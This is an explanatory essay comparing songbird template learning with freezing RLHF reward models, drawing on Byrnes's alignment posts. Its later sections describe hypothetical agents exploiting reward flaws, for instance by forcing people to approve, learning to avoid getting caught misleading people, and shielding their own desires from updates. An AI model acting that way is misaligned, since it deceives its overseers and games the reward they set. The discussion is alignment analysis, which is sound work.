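Zebra finches do most of their memorising by about day 65, but they start practising well before then, and a tutor they meet at day 55 can still displace an earlier one. Their learning is therefore closer to updating the reward model with new data during the first part of policy training and then stopping than to freezing it before policy training begins. White-crowned sparrows, which memorise in spring and start practising in autumn, fit the argument for early freezing better.

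Finches raised without a tutor can copy new notes as adults, so the end of the song-learning period seems to depend on hearing a good tutor as well as on age. The equivalent for developers would be to freeze a reward model once it has learned enough, which may not be early.

Even a songbird could learn poorly if its template froze too early. In the earlier example with three sound channels, silence and the tutor's syllable had equal errors halfway through learning, so a bird whose template froze at that point would score as well by staying silent as by singing correctly.

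### Does a fixed template explain why birds learn well?

Finches learn well by trial and error, and Kasdin and colleagues found that their dopamine rises and falls with the quality of each attempt. The evidence shows that a fixed template is compatible with good learning, but not that it causes good learning, because no experiment has compared birds whose template stayed fixed with otherwise identical birds whose template kept changing. Some evidence even suggests that hearing the tutor again during practice makes the copy more precise.

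A fixed template isn't sufficient either. In *Correctness is its own reward*, the Duke team tested four versions of its simulated circuit. In one, average activity hardly changed with the size of the error. An agent trained on that version learned more slowly and matched only some of the tutor's syllables, even though its target was as fixed as in the others.

A bird does have to avoid learning his template from his own mistakes. This is a reason not to update a reward model on its own scores or on a policy's majority votes, but it doesn't count against updating on fresh human judgements, which are more like hearing the tutor again.

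### How a reward model differs from a template

A finch learns his target from a concrete example, which he can nearly match with practice. In the Duke simulation, the score is minus the average activity of a group of neurons, so it can't rise above zero. Once learning is done, the tutor's song scores closest to that limit. A reward model has to rank answers that nobody has demonstrated, and its scores usually have no known ceiling, so a score higher than any before could come from an unusually good answer or from a flaw in the reward model. Unlike the finch's practice, optimisation tends to move a language model away from the answers its raters compared.

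In the answer-length example, suppose a demonstrator always writes one paragraph beyond the one-line reply, and a template-like reward model scores an answer of length x as −(x − 1)². If developers freeze this model, the policy settles at length 1, where an answer is worth 3 out of a possible 4, and stays there however long training lasts. The frozen straight line led to answers worth nothing. The template-like model is therefore safer to freeze, but the policy can never do better than its demonstrator. That limit matters little for a finch, whose task is to copy its tutor, but developers often turn to RLHF because they want answers better than people can write for them.

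Few known pressures push a bird towards sounds that fool his own evaluator. One possible reason is that he doesn't practise enough to find them. *Rules and mechanisms for efficient two-stage learning in neural circuits* estimates that a zebra finch sings his song about 1,000 times a day and takes about a month to develop its adult form, which makes roughly 30,000 repetitions. But InstructGPT's developers used 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, so a lack of practice probably isn't the main reason.

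The range of possible outputs may matter more. A finch makes small changes to sounds his vocal organ can produce, while a language model can write almost any text. The finch also seems to have little reason to explore far from the target, since his score for distant pitches was almost zero in the model that Toutounji and colleagues fitted.

However, researchers could easily have missed birds that exploit their own evaluators. Researchers can't read a bird's template, so they compare his song with his tutor's or with his own adult song. A finch that had found a sound his evaluator rated too highly would look like a poor copier. Schreiner and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to look for such cases, because the birds they stimulated moved faster towards their own later songs but could end up copying the tutor less accurately.

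### Evolution tuned the timing for one task

The finch's sensitive period evolved for a narrow task. University of Washington's *Fairhall Lab and Columbia University researchers join forces on groundbreaking study* notes that songbirds have brain regions dedicated to learning and producing song. Evolutionary biologists explain sensitive periods partly by the disadvantages of staying adaptable. Without those disadvantages, an animal would do best to keep adjusting to its surroundings all its life.

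Developers have different concerns, including raters' time, computing power and the risk of drift. They also change the task and the policy far more often than evolution changed the finch's. A stopping time that worked for one language model has not been through thousands of generations of selection, and it may be wrong for the next model.

Some songbirds, such as starlings, keep learning songs as adults. If neuroscientists had chosen the starling as their standard laboratory songbird, the same argument would favor never freezing the reward model. *Reward Associated with Singing Behavior Correlates with Opioid-Related Gene Expression* proposes that singing is itself rewarding, and that this reward helps adult starlings learn new songs and helps zebra finches keep theirs stable. If that is right, the same kind of internal reward can support either continued learning or stability.

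People seem to fix some learned traits early and keep updating others. In *Heritability, behaviorism, and within-lifetime RL*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, argues that people mostly keep revising their habits and preferences throughout life. He points to the rapid change in American opinion on gay marriage, but accepts that some things get stuck, such as childhood accents and some phobias. Accents are the closest of these to birdsong, so early fixing may suit vocal learning in particular. A chatbot's reward model covers judgements about honesty, usefulness and tone, which are more like the preferences that people revise.

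### A fixed score with a moving critic

The songbird case supports the more modest conclusion that a learner can keep its standard fixed while its critic keeps changing. In the Duke simulation, the prediction error δ changed both the agent's behaviour and the critic's expected score after each syllable, but never changed the circuit that produced the score. As the agent's syllables came to match the tutor's, δ shrank towards zero.

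A δ near zero shows only that the critic has learned to predict the agent's scores. It could shrink even if the template were a bad copy of the tutor's song. Developers can therefore let a critic update freely, but they can't treat its accuracy as evidence that the reward model is right. The standard actor-critic model can't explain how efficiently finches learn several syllables. That doesn't undermine the general arrangement, because Toutounji and colleagues' alternative replaces the single actor with several that learn from one shared score.

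Byrnes uses birdsong in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) to make a different point, that the reward that teaches a bird how to sing may be a bad guide to when it should practise. In his thought experiment, a bird's brain already contains a fixed song assessor, and rewarding better singing teaches the bird which sounds to make. But the bird also has to choose between practising and looking for food, and a bad singer needs practice most. If the same reward governs that choice, a bad singer will find practice unrewarding and may give up. Rewarding improvement instead doesn't solve the problem, because a bird that improves slowly would still get little reward for practising.

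Byrnes's solution is to send different signals to different circuits. The circuit that controls the song gets more reward when the song is better, while the circuit that controls how the bird spends its time gets more reward for practising when the song is worse. *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, an earlier post by Byrnes, quotes a finding that fits the first part of this proposal. In one dopamine-producing region of the songbird brain, fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons connect to the vocal motor system, and these were the ones that carried signals about song quality. The finding doesn't show that another circuit gets more reward for practising when the song is worse. Byrnes has since added a warning that the post contains important errors, mostly about how the brain implements the general scheme.

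The assessor in this example is built in, whereas a finch learns much of his from a tutor, but in both cases freezing the assessor doesn't determine how its scores are used. A developer could use one frozen reward model both to reward good answers and to select the prompts with the lowest-scoring answers for extra training.

*Reward Is Not Enough* also suggests why the parts of the brain that calculate reward seem to learn little or nothing. If they were trained to maximise the reward they calculate, they could raise it without the animal doing any better. Byrnes gives the example of a camper frightened by a spider. If his whole brain learned to avoid that negative reward, his visual system might become less likely to recognise spiders. This is a reason not to train the evaluator on the policy's reward, but the evaluator could still learn from other data.

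### Byrnes on under- and over-sculpting

Byrnes gives a more direct argument for halting updates in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He considers a hypothetical AI agent that learns roughly as a human brain does. Programmers write the agent's reward function, and the agent learns a value function that estimates how good a plan would be. Byrnes uses "desires" to mean whatever the value function favours. Trying a new activity and finding it rewarding changes the agent's desires, whereas learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only its beliefs.

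Byrnes thinks any reward function we now know how to write has flaws. For instance, if the reward includes human approval, the agent could score highly by forcing people to approve. The more closely the value function matches the reward function, the more the agent will try to exploit such flaws. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. One remedy would be to stop updating the value function while the agent keeps learning about the world.

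But Byrnes thinks that switching off all these updates at a set time is too crude. It would work if the agent learned what its programmers intended before it learned the flaws, just as a statistical model may learn a real pattern before it fits noise, but the agent might learn them in the other order. For example, trainers can penalise an agent for misleading people only when they notice, so the same rewards fit both "don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people". Byrnes expects the agent to learn the second desire first, because it is tied directly to people's visible annoyance, so stopping early would preserve the wrong desire.

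More selective limits on updating might work better. Byrnes suggests that human compassion may depend on such a limit. On this hypothesis, part of the brain learns to detect other people only when they are physically present, but it still responds to thoughts about them when they are absent. If it kept updating in their absence, people might learn that hurting someone far away has no unpleasant consequences. An agent could also limit its own updates by avoiding certain experiences, much as a person might refuse to try cigarettes for fear of becoming addicted. This would preserve bad desires as well as good ones.

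Stopping updates too soon, or under-sculpting, has its own drawbacks, including path dependence. The agent's final goals depend on what it happened to learn before the updates stopped, and perhaps even on the random numbers used to start training. This makes its behaviour harder to predict than that of an agent that maximises a known reward function.

Byrnes is more worried about new concepts. Suppose developers give an agent a strong desire for human flourishing and protect that desire from change. "Human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations, and new technology could create situations where only some of them apply. A person can think about such a case from several angles and notice whether it seems good or bad. The agent has no access to those reactions, so it might extend the concept in a way people would find obviously wrong.

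Some readers of the post were less worried because current language models already judge unfamiliar moral cases fairly well. Byrnes replied that today's models are basically fine, mainly because they learn by imitating human data, but that he expects future systems to rely on imitation much less. He and these readers therefore disagree partly about how developers will build advanced AI. Another reader pointed out that an agent could have both problems at once, although "under" and "over" suggest a safe middle.

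### Why the argument doesn't carry over directly to RLHF

*Reward Function Design*, a companion piece from December 2025, gives "learned reward model" and "learned critic" as other names for the value function. This makes it easy to read Byrnes as recommending frozen reward models. In RLHF, however, the reward model and the critic are separate components, and the flaw is in a different place.

| | Byrnes's agent | RLHF |
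|---|---|---|
| Main source of flaws | The reward function that programmers wrote | The learned reward model |
| What the learned part approximates | The flawed reward function | People's judgement |
| Effect of a closer approximation | The agent wants to exploit more of the flaws | The policy has fewer flaws to exploit |
| Effect of stopping early | May keep the agent from learning to want the flaws | Leaves the reward model's flaws in place |

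Byrnes also separates the two cases. The usual safeguards in RLHF keep a policy's behaviour close to examples where the reward model is reliable. Byrnes wants to keep desires from changing while still allowing new behaviour, because a capable agent would have to come up with plans nobody demonstrated. A desire can exist without having affected behaviour, as when someone wants to visit Paris for years but never goes. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* likewise describes aligning such agents as different from aligning today's language models, and much harder.

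Byrnes's proposal doesn't match the songbird case either. In the simulated bird, the template stays fixed while the critic learns, but Byrnes considers restricting updates of the value function, which is closer to the critic. The agent uses its value function to choose between plans, so freezing it would affect what the agent tries to do. Freezing the bird's critic would have a smaller effect, mainly making learning noisier, because the critic only supplies an expected score for comparison.

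The argument does become relevant to RLHF when the human feedback is flawed. People's ratings then correspond to the badly written reward function, and the reward model to the learned approximation. In the answer-length example where raters grew fonder of long answers, each update fitted the reward model more closely to a worsening signal, so freezing early would have helped. But Byrnes's objection to plain early stopping applies here too. If the raters had favoured long answers from the first batch of comparisons, a reward model frozen after that batch would have kept their bias.
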